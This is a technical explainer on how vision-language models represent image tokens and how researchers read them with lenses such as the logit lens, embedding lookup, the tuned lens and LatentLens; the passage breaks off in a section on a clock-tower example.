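# What image tokens mean inside vision-language models: reading them in words, layer by layer and model by model

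## How an image enters a language model and what it means to read it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Given a photograph of a dog on a sofa and the question "What is the dog lying on?", it answers in words. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, converts the picture into a few hundred vectors (lists of numbers). These enter the language model where the vectors for words would normally go, so no separate program captions the picture first. The vectors are called image tokens, or "visual tokens" in many papers.

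Every word vector that enters a language model stands for an entry in its vocabulary, but an image token does not. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, described the vectors that arrive from the image side as having "no semantic meaning when decoded through the vocabulary", although they did find fitting words in later layers. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, dispute the claim about the incoming vectors. Using a different way of looking up words, they found fitting ones for about two thirds of the image tokens they sampled across 15 VLMs, from the input onward. Much of this disagreement is about what it takes to read a vector, and it is hard to follow without knowing how these models process images.

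### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is a good example because it is simple and interpretability researchers often study it. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from two existing networks, the CLIP vision encoder and the Vicuna language model, joined by a small connector (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels on a side, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is 588 numbers. Treating a picture as a sequence of pieces, like the words of a sentence, goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The paper showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, could classify images without the convolutional networks that computer vision then relied on.

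CLIP passes the 576 patches through its layers and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. It was trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption, so language has already influenced how it represents images. Its layers use attention, which lets one position in a sequence draw information from others, and in CLIP each patch can draw on every other patch. An image token therefore corresponds to one patch by position, but its content may come from anywhere in the picture. For example, the vector for a patch on the dog's ear can already contain information about the sofa.

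A vector of 1,024 numbers does not fit into Vicuna, whose word vectors have 4,096 numbers in the smaller version and 5,120 in the larger. The projector (also "connector" or "adapter") closes the gap. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a two-layer network that converts each patch vector separately. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes for the larger version: 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers go in, and 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers come out. Those are the image tokens. The model lines them up in front of the vectors for the question,

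$$\mathbf{x} = [\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_{576}, \mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_T],$$

where each $\mathbf{p}$ is an image token and each $\mathbf{e}$ is the vector for a piece of text, and sends the whole sequence through the language model. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers, and from here on they apply the same operations to both kinds of vector.

Other model families use different numbers of patches and tokens. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model pools the resulting 4,096 vectors into 256 before the language model receives them, so each token covers sixteen patches. Qwen3-VL merges neighbouring patches two by two, and its number of tokens varies with the image. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 265 tokens per image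 over 740 photographs.

Qwen3-VL also takes extra features from the middle of the vision encoder and adds them to the image positions after each of the language model's first three layers, as *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes. The vector at an image position in layer 3 therefore depends on more than the language model's original input, which complicates any account of how image tokens develop with depth.

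Gemma 4 12B, a 2026 model, has no vision encoder. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes the replacement as a single matrix multiplication with position information and normalisation. Grootendorst reports in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B* that this replacement processes each 48-by-48-pixel patch separately and has about 35 million parameters, compared with about 550 million for the encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models. The language model must therefore interpret the picture on its own. Neo, Krojer, Kitano and their colleagues all studied models with an encoder, so their results may not apply to this one.

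### Hidden states and the two vocabulary matrices

The vector that a position holds after a given layer is its hidden state. A layer computes the next one by addition:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell-1}$ is the state of position $i$ coming into layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention brings in from other positions, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. For example, the word "bank" starts from the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", and attention to the preceding word then makes the two states differ. Because each layer adds to the old state rather than overwriting it, much of the input can remain after the last layer.

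LLaVA-1.5-7B represents one picture as 576 vectors at the input and another 576 after each of its 32 layers. That makes 19,008 unlabeled vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

Labels exist in two places in the model. One is the input embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. When the text contains "dog", the model fetches the row for "dog" and uses it as the starting vector at that position. In Gemma 3 27B, the table has 262,208 rows of 5,376 numbers each (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*). Image tokens bypass this table. Their vectors come from the projector, which can output any vector, so they need not match a row or be close to one.

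The output matrix, or unembedding matrix, is at the other end of the model. The model multiplies the final hidden state by this matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next word. After "The capital of France is", the entry for "Paris" should score highest.

At the position of "is" in that sentence, the input matrix supplies the vector for "is", while the output matrix reads "Paris" from the final hidden state. In the early layers the state mostly reflects the current word, and by the last layer it has to reflect the next one. The latter may not hold for an image token, because training never scores what the model would predict at an image position. In the original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), only the words of the answer count towards the training loss.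 Any sensible word that the output matrix returns at an image position is therefore a by-product of training.

To look up the nearest label for a vector one needs a measure of nearness, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, although one is twice as long. (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. Neo and colleagues note that image tokens tend to be much longer vectors than word tokens, so ignoring length is convenient here. A single score means little, so we check whether the vector for a dog patch scores higher with "dog" than with "train", "the" and a few hundred thousand other candidates.

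In this field, a lens is any method that turns a hidden state into words. The simplest lenses look up the hidden state in one of the two matrices. Krojer and colleagues instead compare it with the hidden states of words in real sentences.

### Why the question does not change the image tokens

Most VLMs inherit causal attention from the language model. A position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. The model enforces this with a mask that it adds to the attention scores:

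$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

The causal mask gives every later position a score of minus infinity, which becomes an attention weight of zero, so a token cannot draw on anything that comes after it. Most VLMs place the image before the question, so their image tokens cannot depend on the question. At every layer of LLaVA-1.5, the hidden states at the 576 image positions are the same whether the question is about the dog, the sofa or the wallpaper. The question does affect how much the later text positions draw from each image position.

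A question about the number of cars in a picture cannot change how the layers process that picture, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Understanding*, regard this as a defect. But it helps anyone who wants to know what image tokens contain, because one can record the hidden states once, from the image alone, and the result holds for every question that might follow. Kitano and colleagues recorded them this way, giving their three models a picture and no prompt.

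Text that comes before an image can affect how the model processes it. Wang and colleagues put a system message (standing instructions to the model) before the image, and in a longer conversation a second image would come after everything already written about the first. The architecture also doesn't require the image to come first. When training the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the first question before or after the image.

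Causal attention also gives image tokens unequal access to one another. Models flatten the grid row by row from the top left, so each image token can draw only on the image tokens before it, and the first can draw on none. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) compared how well models that differed only in this respect assigned image regions to objects, and reports severe "context starvation" in the early patches. CLIP's attention has already mixed information between patches before they reach the language model, which presumably reduces the effect without removing it.

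Gemma 3 avoids the imbalance because tokens of the same image attend to each other in both directions, as Ji describes, while text stays causal. The image tokens still cannot attend to the question. They can in PaliGemma, an earlier Google model. *PaliGemma* (2024) explains that attention is unrestricted across image and prompt so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task. Wang and colleagues changed the mask in ordinary VLMs to let image tokens attend to the question, and scores on 12 benchmarks rose by 6.2% on average. When image tokens can attend to the prompt, a description of an image token holds only for the prompt that produced it.

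### A small projector is enough

Very little training enables Vicuna to describe a picture from 576 unfamiliar vectors, which is surprising because it learned language from text.

In an early demonstration, *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) kept a language model of 7 billion parameters frozen (unchanged) and trained a vision encoder to turn each image into two vectors that made the language model produce the right caption. On a standard test of questions about images, which the system had not trained for, it got 29.5% right, against 26.2% for a version trained on blacked-out images. With four worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 38.2% and 33.3%. Both margins are modest. Letting the language model change during training lowered accuracy (to 24.0% without examples), so the ability did not come from adapting the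 language model.

Their encoder was still being trained, so it could learn to produce whatever the language model responded to. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze both the image encoder and the language model, GPT-J, and trained only one linear layer between them. With CLIP as the encoder, the captions scored 54.9 on a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 47.5 for their own version of a system that also tunes parts on both sides of that layer. With a randomly weighted encoder, the score was 4.8. A linear map can do little more than stretch, rotate and mix its input, so most of the structure must already be in the encoder's vectors, in a form GPT-J can use.

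How much information about the image gets across depends on the encoder. BEIT, which learned from images without labels or captions, scored 22.3. With BEIT, captions of animal photographs named the right animal 13% of the time, compared with 59% for CLIP. But the wrong animals tended to be close relatives of the right one or to share many of its properties, so some information about the animal did get across.

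LLaVA starts from the same recipe. In the first stage of training, Liu and colleagues changed only the projector, using 595,000 image-caption pairs, and likened this to training a "compatible visual tokenizer" for a frozen language model. In the second stage they updated the language model too. The released LLaVA is therefore not a clean case of the puzzle, because its language model could adapt to image tokens. To get clean cases, Krojer and colleagues trained nine VLMs in which only the projector changed. These models' captions averaged 6.0 on a ten-point scale, compared with 8.5 for the fully trained Qwen2-VL-7B. Why training only the projector works is an open question. Models may learn a lot about the visible world from text, or vision and language networks may develop similar structure independently.

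### Description, resemblance and use

It is tempting to say that the projector translates the image into words. That phrase bundles three claims that can come apart.

One claim is that an image token can be described in words. To test this, researchers apply a lens to the token's hidden state, and a judge decides whether the resulting words fit the image patch. If they don't fit, the problem may be the lens rather than the token. Some content also has no good word. For example, Kitano and colleagues found directions in the hidden states that track a token's position in the picture, and the vocabulary has no entry for a position like "slightly left of the middle, near the top."

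Another claim is that an image token resembles the model's own representation of text, so that the hidden state for a patch of dog lies near the hidden states that sentences about dogs produce. This claim is about distances between vectors, and it can be false even when the token can be successfully described. For example, a classifier could learn to pick out dog patches perfectly even if their vectors lay far from every text vector. Closeness can also mislead. In follow-up work, Krojer and colleagues found that in some models a few text vectors, called hubs, were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens regardless of what the image showed.

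To find out whether the model uses the content of image tokens, one has to change something and watch the output, because looking at hidden states cannot settle the question. Neo and colleagues, for example, replaced the image tokens over an object with an average token and checked whether LLaVA-1.5 still named the object. A model can use image tokens that nobody can read. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J captioned pictures whether or not any of its image tokens had a description.

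A model can also contain image features that don't affect its answer. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph and fed the new version only to the deeper entry points of Qwen3-VL, leaving the original at the input. In the 8B and 32B versions, none of the answers about the object's colour changed. When the recoloured version went in at the input instead, 65 to 74% of the answers changed. The original DeepStack model, which has the same general design, showed the opposite pattern, with 63% of answers following the deeper entries and 5% following the input. If a red bus is recoloured blue, then, a model can contain features from the blue version and still answer "red". A lens that returned "blue" there would read the features correctly but be a poor guide to the answer. Krojer and colleagues list this among the limits of their own study, which measured how well descriptions fit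 the image but did not test whether the content behind them affects what the VLM does.

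## Matching image tokens to the model's vocabulary

Researchers need a description of an image token before they can test whether the model uses what the description names. The easiest source is the language model's own vocabulary. A researcher can compare the hidden state at an image position with every vector in the input or output embedding matrix and see which words score highest.

Krojer and colleagues give a three-step recipe that covers both matrices. It needs a set of reference vectors $\mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_n$, each with a label, and a function $f$ that scores how well two vectors match. For a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$:

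1. Compute the score $s_j = f(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{r}_j)$ for every reference vector.
2. Keep the $k$ vectors with the highest scores (often five).
3. Return their labels.

The method always returns five words, even for a vector of random numbers, so the words count as evidence only if they match the picture more often than they would by chance.

### Two matrices and two scores

Embedding lookup takes its reference vectors from the input matrix and scores them by cosine similarity. If $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the row for vocabulary entry $j$, the score is

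$$s_j = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{e}_j).$$

The logit lens takes its reference vectors $\mathbf{u}_j$ from the output matrix and uses the plain inner product:

$$s_j = \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{u}_j.$$

The logit lens computes logits the way the model does at its final layer, but from the hidden state of an intermediate layer. It was introduced in 2020 to show how a text model's prediction develops from layer to layer.

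So the two methods differ in the matrix and in the score, and the score alone can change the answer. The following example uses a hidden state $\mathbf{h} = (3, 4, 1)$, a vocabulary of two words, and the same matrix for both scores, to isolate the effect of vector length.

| Word | Vector | Inner product with $\mathbf{h}$ | Cosine with $\mathbf{h}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clock" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0.98 |
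| "the" | (2, 0, 2) | 8 | 0.55 |

The inner product ranks "the" first, while cosine ranks "clock" first. The hidden state points in almost exactly the same direction as the vector for "clock", but the vector for "the" is 2.8 times as long, and the inner product grows with length. In a real output matrix, a long vector gives a word an advantage with every hidden state that points even roughly in its direction.

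The length of $\mathbf{h}$ affects neither ranking. Halving $\mathbf{h}$ halves every inner product and leaves the cosines unchanged. But length does affect the probabilities. With scores of 8 and 5, the softmax gives "the" 95%, and with scores of 4 and 2.5 it gives 82%. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, image tokens were often ten to a hundred times as long as text tokens. The logit lens as written above can therefore return a probability near 100% at an image position just because $\mathbf{h}$ is long. Most current language models normalise the hidden state just before the output matrix, which the formula above omits. Including this step removes the effect of overall length, but it also rescales each dimension separately, which can reorder the words.

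### Object words in the later layers of LLaVA

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 and found that, in the middle to late layers, words that fit the picture appeared over the right patches. This surprised them. The lens works on text models because training teaches them to move each hidden state towards the next word, but LLaVA was not trained to predict anything at its image positions. On a photograph of someone in a patterned sweater, the lens returned "swe" as well as "diam" and "cross", which they took to be parts of a description of the pattern.

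To measure this, they used 170 photographs from COCO, a standard collection with labelled objects. Each showed an object about half as wide and a third as high as the picture. They counted how many of the object's patches had the object's name as their top word. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of these patches did. That layer was on average number 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer.

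Picking the best layer separately for every image inflates the result a little, because each peak is partly luck. But the test is also strict, since it counts "wheel" on a patch of bicycle or "puppy" on a dog as a miss. So 23.7% is a poor estimate of how many image tokens have a fitting word. It is still good evidence that the lens picks up something real, because a random draw from a vocabulary of 32,000 would almost never produce the right name.

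A smaller check on Qwen2-VL-2B, with 253 images, found the same pattern, but 6.5% of patches matched, about a quarter of the earlier rate. The best layer was on average 25.1 of 29. Unlike LLaVA, this model had a few matches even in the early layers.

Some of the lens's results were odd. In a picture of apples, numbers that might be a count of the apples appeared over background patches. When Neo and colleagues overwrote those image tokens, the numbers still appeared and the model's description of the picture stayed the same. They suspect the numbers are a by-product of the language model's processing. In another picture, the lens returned the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean.

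### Using the input matrix instead

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared the two lenses in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* They argue that the output matrix cannot show whether a word comes from the vision encoder and projector or from the language model's layers. But either matrix can be applied at the input, before any layer has run, which weakens this argument. A better reason to try the input matrix is that text enters the model through it. If early hidden states resemble any word vectors, they should resemble the ones in that matrix.

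Their test checks whether each object label that COCO gives for a picture appears among the top five words of any image token. They ran it on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3-8B and a Qwen2.5-VL model. In the shallow and middle layers of all four models, embedding lookup found more of the labels than the logit lens did.

This way of counting is lenient because, with LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, each label has 2,880 chances to match per picture. If the words were drawn at random from 32,000 entries, a given label would turn up in about 9% of pictures. But both lenses get the same number of chances, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either score.

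Fan and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of image tokens inside an object's COCO bounding box that returned that object's label. This share was around 2% at the input, rose quickly over the first layers and settled at around 10% after the seventh. These figures are not comparable with Neo and colleagues' 23.7%, because Neo and colleagues used large objects and the best layer for each image, and because a bounding box also contains background.

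The rise from 2% to 10% could mean that the projector only partly converts image tokens into word-like vectors and the language model does the rest. Fan and colleagues have some evidence on this from versions of LLaVA trained to receive image tokens at layer 4, 5, 6, 8 or 10 instead of at the input. The share of tokens with a fitting label on entry stayed nearly the same, so the projector did not learn to produce more word-like vectors to make up for having fewer layers after it. The increase came later, spread over the remaining layers.

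The supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* gives an example of such a list of words for a patch that contains the digit 9. At the input, the nearest entries are "9", "integer" and "8". By layer 6 they are "9", "integer" and "nine", and by layer 16 "9", "nine" and "September", the ninth month. When asked for the colour of the digit, the model answered "green", although no word related to green appeared at any layer. It still answered "green" after Fan and colleagues recoloured the digit blue, and changed its answer only when they changed the background. The colour in the answer therefore came from the surroundings, so a lens on the digit's own patch would not be expected to show it.

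### Why the output matrix returns the next word

Krojer and colleagues tried the logit lens on pictures of written text, where it is clear what a patch contains. In a model that joins the CLIP encoder to the language model OLMo-7B, an image token over the written word "couch" decoded to "es" or "potato". Both make sense as continuations, as in "couches" and "couch potato". But a judge who asks whether "es" describes the patch will say no and count the token as unreadable, even though the model could hardly have produced "es" without recognising "couch".

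This can happen because the layers apply the same weights to text and image tokens. Training has shaped those weights to turn the current word into a prediction of the next one at text positions, and they do something similar to an image token that resembles a word. Training does not correct this, because the last layer's output at an image position does not affect the loss.

Earlier layers do get a training signal at image positions, since text positions draw on them through attention. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, argue that this signal is weak for most image tokens. They added a direct one. If a patch $s$ lies inside the box around a cat, their extra loss raises the probability of "cat" at that patch, and elsewhere in the picture it lowers it. For a patch inside the box, the gradient with respect to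 the last hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{h}_s} = \sum_j p_j \mathbf{u}_j - \mathbf{u}_{\text{cat}},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the logit lens gives to word $j$. Training moves the state against the gradient, so it moves towards the output vector for "cat" and away from the average of the words that the lens currently returns.

The result is a much cleaner map of where the cat is. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki thresholded the maps and compared the resulting outlines with the true ones. On the RefCOCO benchmark, the overlap score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 65.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 71.2 with the extra loss. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it rose from 61.2 to 67.8. These gains are unsurprising, since the extra loss trains the model to suit the lens. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B also got better at answering whether an object was in the picture, from 90.5% to 93.9% correct, so the benefit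 was not limited to the maps.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also say that logit lens maps often work badly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, and they show some blurred and scattered examples. They attribute this to attention moving image information out of image tokens and into text tokens. The problem with this explanation is that when the image comes first, the causal mask stops image positions from attending to any later text, and a text position that attends to an image token leaves that token unchanged. Their scores also don't clearly show that the maps are worse on newer models. Before any fine-tuning, the maps from Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.2 and those from LLaVA scored 59.4.

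### Fragments and missing words

Language models split uncommon words into pieces, and a vocabulary lens can return only one piece at a time. Neo and colleagues had to guess that "diam" stood for "diamond". Krojer and colleagues studied one model whose vocabulary splits "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", so it has no single entry for the correct word. Their logit lens results also include punctuation, characters that do not display, and unrelated words in Chinese.

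Embedding lookup has the same limitation. Fan and colleagues found groups of image tokens that hardly vary between pictures, and the nearest entries for two of these groups were "igh" and "jav". Neither fragment describes anything, and each was matched only because its row happened to be closest.

Even a whole word can be too general. "Clock" fits a patch that shows a clock, but it doesn't distinguish an alarm clock from a clock face on a church tower. Each matrix also supplies the same vectors at every layer, although the hidden states at layer 3 and layer 30 may have little in common.

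### Removing a direction that all text shares

Late layers can produce another kind of uninformative result. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens at layers 26 to 28 and found patches that decoded to a comma, "a", "in", "by" or "and". These tokens are among the most common in English text and have nothing to do with objects such as a bench or a refrigerator.

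Saini and colleagues suspected a component that image tokens share with text in general. To find it, they collected the vectors of words in captions and computed their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The leading directions were nearly the same for several different sets of captions, which suggests that they reflect language at large and not the topic of any one dataset. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the average text vector and $\mathbf{k}_1, \dots, \mathbf{k}_K$ are the leading directions, the correction to an image token $\mathbf{v}$ is

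$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big((\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{m}) \cdot \mathbf{k}_i\big)\, \mathbf{k}_i.$$

Along each of these directions, the formula sets the image token's value to that of the average text vector, so image tokens can differ from each other only along the remaining directions.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the shared direction is $(1, 0)$, the text average is $(1, 0)$ and the image token is $(9, 2)$. The output vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "a" and $(0.2, 1)$ for "bench". Before the correction, "a" scores 9 and "bench" scores 3.8. The correction changes the token to $(1, 2)$, so "a" scores 1 and "bench" scores 2.2. The token's second component, which favours "bench", is 2 both before and after the correction, but the large shared component outweighed it before.

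In the real model, a patch that had decoded to a comma now gave "bench", another gave "deck", and one that had decoded to "by" gave "refrigerator". Saini and colleagues show eleven patches from four pictures and don't report how often the correction works on a larger sample. In a broader test, a simple classifier trying to detect 80 kinds of object from the image tokens did better with the correction at every depth. Removing a direction cannot add information, so the correction must have removed a large, useless component that interfered with the classifier.

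The correction also reduced the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image, from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA's captions covered slightly fewer of the objects that were present (75.1%, down from 77.9%), but Qwen's coverage did not fall.

Saini and colleagues conclude that training pushes image tokens too close to text and that language statistics then overshadow the visual detail. The drop in invented objects gives this some support. The decoded words alone would also fit a milder explanation, in which late hidden states of every kind have a component that favours common tokens and the visual content remains intact. Under either explanation, a comma at the top of the list is weak evidence about what else the token contains.

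### The tuned lens

The logit lens can also fail on text-only models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it does not produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produces nothing readable before layer 21.

The paper attributes this to representational drift, in which a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. According to the documentation for the accompanying software, *Tuned Lens*, hidden states may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. If "dog" lies along one direction at layer 5 and another at the output, then applying the output matrix at layer 5 will measure the wrong direction.

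The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned adjustment at each layer $\ell$,

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{W}_\ell \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_\ell,$$

and then applies the output matrix as before. Training chooses $\mathbf{W}_\ell$ and $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, q_\ell),$$

a measure of how far the lens's word probabilities $q_\ell$ are from those that the model computes after its last layer. It is zero when the two agree. No one has to label anything, because the model's own final output is the target. In the GPT-Neo example, the tuned lens gives readable predictions in layers where the logit lens does not.

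It seems a natural remedy for image tokens, and Krojer and colleagues tried it. They trained the adjustments only on image positions, using about 1.15 million image tokens from 2,000 pictures. They chose the three model pairs where the logit lens had done worst and the one where it had done best. The figures below give the percentage of image tokens for which a judge accepted at least one of the top five words, averaged over layers.

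| Language model and vision encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | +1.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | −3.4 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | −9.1 |

The training target probably explains much of this. A perfect tuned lens would return at every layer what the output matrix returns after the last layer. At a text position, that is the model's actual prediction and is useful to see early, but at an image position the prediction is never used. If the last layer turns "couch" into "es", the tuned lens learns to return "es" at earlier layers.

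OLMo with CLIP is a partial exception. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens in the early layers but fell 31 to 44 points behind it at layers 24 to 31. The adjustment should have had little to correct so close to the output, and Krojer and colleagues had started each adjustment at zero and penalised large weights to prevent this kind of drift. The training may have gone wrong at those layers, but four model pairs with one training recipe are not enough to tell.

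### Which lens to use

Embedding lookup is a sensible first test at the input and in the early layers. It needs no training or data beyond the model itself, and it directly checks whether the projector puts image tokens near the model's input word embeddings. A good match is much more informative than a poor one, because embedding lookup can miss tokens that other methods match to words. Across the 15 VLMs studied by Krojer and colleagues, it found a fitting word for 32% of image tokens and the logit lens for 24%, both less than half the share found by their own method, which uses words in sentences.

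In later layers the logit lens is the better choice, especially for someone who already knows which words to compare. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used it to find out whether LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B represent the colour, material or shape of an object. They ignored the top five words and looked at how the right answer ranked against its competitors:

$$s = \frac{\text{number of competing words that rank below the right one}}{\text{number of competing words}}$$

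Suppose the object is a yellow car, and "yellow" ranks 900th in the whole vocabulary but above every other colour. The score is then 1, even though a reader of the top five words would see no colour. Commas and articles can fill the top of the list without changing the order of the colours.

Veikherman and colleagues computed these scores for the object's patches at every layer and trained a small classifier on them. They measured success by the chance that a colour the object has gets a higher score than one it lacks, so guessing would give 0.5. In LLaVA, the rank-based classifier reached 0.97 for colour and 0.91 for shape, while a method based on the word's highest probability reached 0.79 and 0.64. The comparison somewhat favoured the classifier, which used a separate score for each layer, while the other method used a single number. Both methods also relied on human annotations to identify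 the object's patches.

Using all the layers helps because the right one is hard to guess. In LLaVA, patches of a plate decoded to nothing useful until the middle layers, where they decoded to "plate", "white" and "round". Patches of a hat and a bowl had "hat" and "bowl" as their top words from the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later. In Qwen2.5-VL, an object's material could be read from the ranks in early layers, but its colour became clear only near the end. Someone who checked only one middle layer might have concluded that the model represented the object's material but not its colour.

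## Matching image tokens to words in sentences

The input and output matrices each have one vector per vocabulary entry, but inside the model a word's hidden state depends on its context. Benno Krojer, first author of *LatentLens*, gave the example of "dog" in "here's my black dog" and "I'm eating a hot dog" in a 2026 talk at Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University. Each matrix has only one vector for "dog", which covers both the animal and the sausage.

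Image tokens also contain context from the rest of the picture, so the token over a dog's ear may be closer to "ear" at the end of "a brown dog's ear" than to the word "ear" alone. LatentLens, a method from Krojer and colleagues, therefore compares image tokens with the hidden states of words in real phrases. It runs about three million phrases through the language model, stores some of the resulting hidden states, and finds the ones closest to an image token.

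This probably also explains why LatentLens does not return the next word, as the logit lens did when it gave "potato" for an image token over the written word "couch". If the image token predicts "potato", so does the stored vector for "couch" in a sentence, and the two can still be close. LatentLens labels each stored vector with the word that was in the sentence, so it returns "couch". In the same model, the best matches for pictures of text were exactly the words in the picture.

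### An earlier use of contextual vectors

Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, had already compared image tokens with contextual vectors, but they wanted to detect wrong answers. Suppose a VLM says that a ball is blue. The logit lens can check whether the picture contains any blue, but the blue might belong to the sky. The hidden state at the word "blue" in the answer comes after a question about the ball, so it can also reflect which object the colour belongs to.

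Their method, ContextualLens, averages the hidden states of the $k$ answer tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$ at one layer and finds the image token $p_j$ that is most similar to the average:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_j \; \cos\!\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{h}^{\ell_T}(t_i),\; \mathbf{h}^{\ell_I}(p_j)\Big)$$

A low value suggests that nothing in the picture supports the answer. The text layer $\ell_T$ and the image layer $\ell_I$ can differ. In one of the two VLMs tested, text layer 27 and image layer 13 worked well for every type of question.

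For Qwen2-VL-7B, contextual vectors had an average precision of 0.911 on questions about attributes such as colour, compared with 0.830 for the logit lens and 0.812 for random scores. On questions that compare two objects, the figures were 0.685, 0.558 and 0.548. The logit lens was therefore barely better than chance on both kinds of question. Contextual vectors helped less with counting, where the probabilities that the model gave to its own answer did better (0.956 against 0.889). Phukan and colleagues explain that a patch showing a car has little in common with the word "two".

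ContextualLens needs an answer to test, while LatentLens searches for a description without a candidate. Their reference vectors also differ. ContextualLens uses the hidden states of the answer, which comes after the image, so some of the similarity may come from information that attention copied from the image tokens. That is acceptable when tracing an answer back to the picture, but it would undermine a claim that image tokens resemble ordinary text. LatentLens avoids this copying by taking its vectors from phrases processed without any picture.

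### Building the index and searching it

The phrases come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with short descriptions of individual regions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field". LatentLens uses the descriptions and leaves out the photographs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run each of the 2.99 million phrases through the language model.
2. Record the hidden states of its tokens at eight layers. For each vocabulary entry, keep a random sample of at most 20 vectors per layer, and note which phrase each came from.
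3. Run a picture through the VLM and take the hidden state of one image token at the layer of interest.
4. Compute its cosine similarity with every stored vector from all eight layers, and keep the five highest.
5. Return the word at each matched position, along with its phrase.

If $\mathbf{r}_{j,t}^{m}$ is the stored vector for token $t$ of phrase $j$ at layer $m$, then the score for an image token $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

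$$s = \cos\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell},\, \mathbf{r}_{j,t}^{m}\big),$$

where $m$ and $\ell$ can be different layers.

The phrase also solves the problem of word fragments. If the matched token is a piece of "belfry", a vocabulary lens can return only that piece, but this method can join it to its neighbours and return the full word. In one Qwen2 model, an image token matched "tunic" in "man wearing white short sleeve tunic". When Krojer and colleagues randomly picked another phrase containing the same vocabulary entry, they got "two unicorns dancing together", presumably because both words contain the piece "unic".

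Text attention is causal, so a stored vector can reflect only its own word and the words before it. In "stone tower with gold clocks", the vector for "clocks" can contain information about the tower and the gold, but in "clocks on a stone tower" it would be the same as for "clocks" alone. Words after the matched word therefore don't affect the match, although the reader sees them in the returned phrase.

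This kind of search suits image tokens better than text tokens, because an image token has no exact copy in the index. As Krojer pointed out at Bau Lab, a text token's nearest neighbour would trivially be the same token in the same sentence, if the index contained that sentence.

### One patch on a clock tower

For an image token over a church tower with a clock, the logit lens returns unrelated entries at the input. Near the output, it returns "clock" among the usual fragments and punctuation. Embedding lookup could at best return "clock" and "tower" as separate entries, without connecting them.

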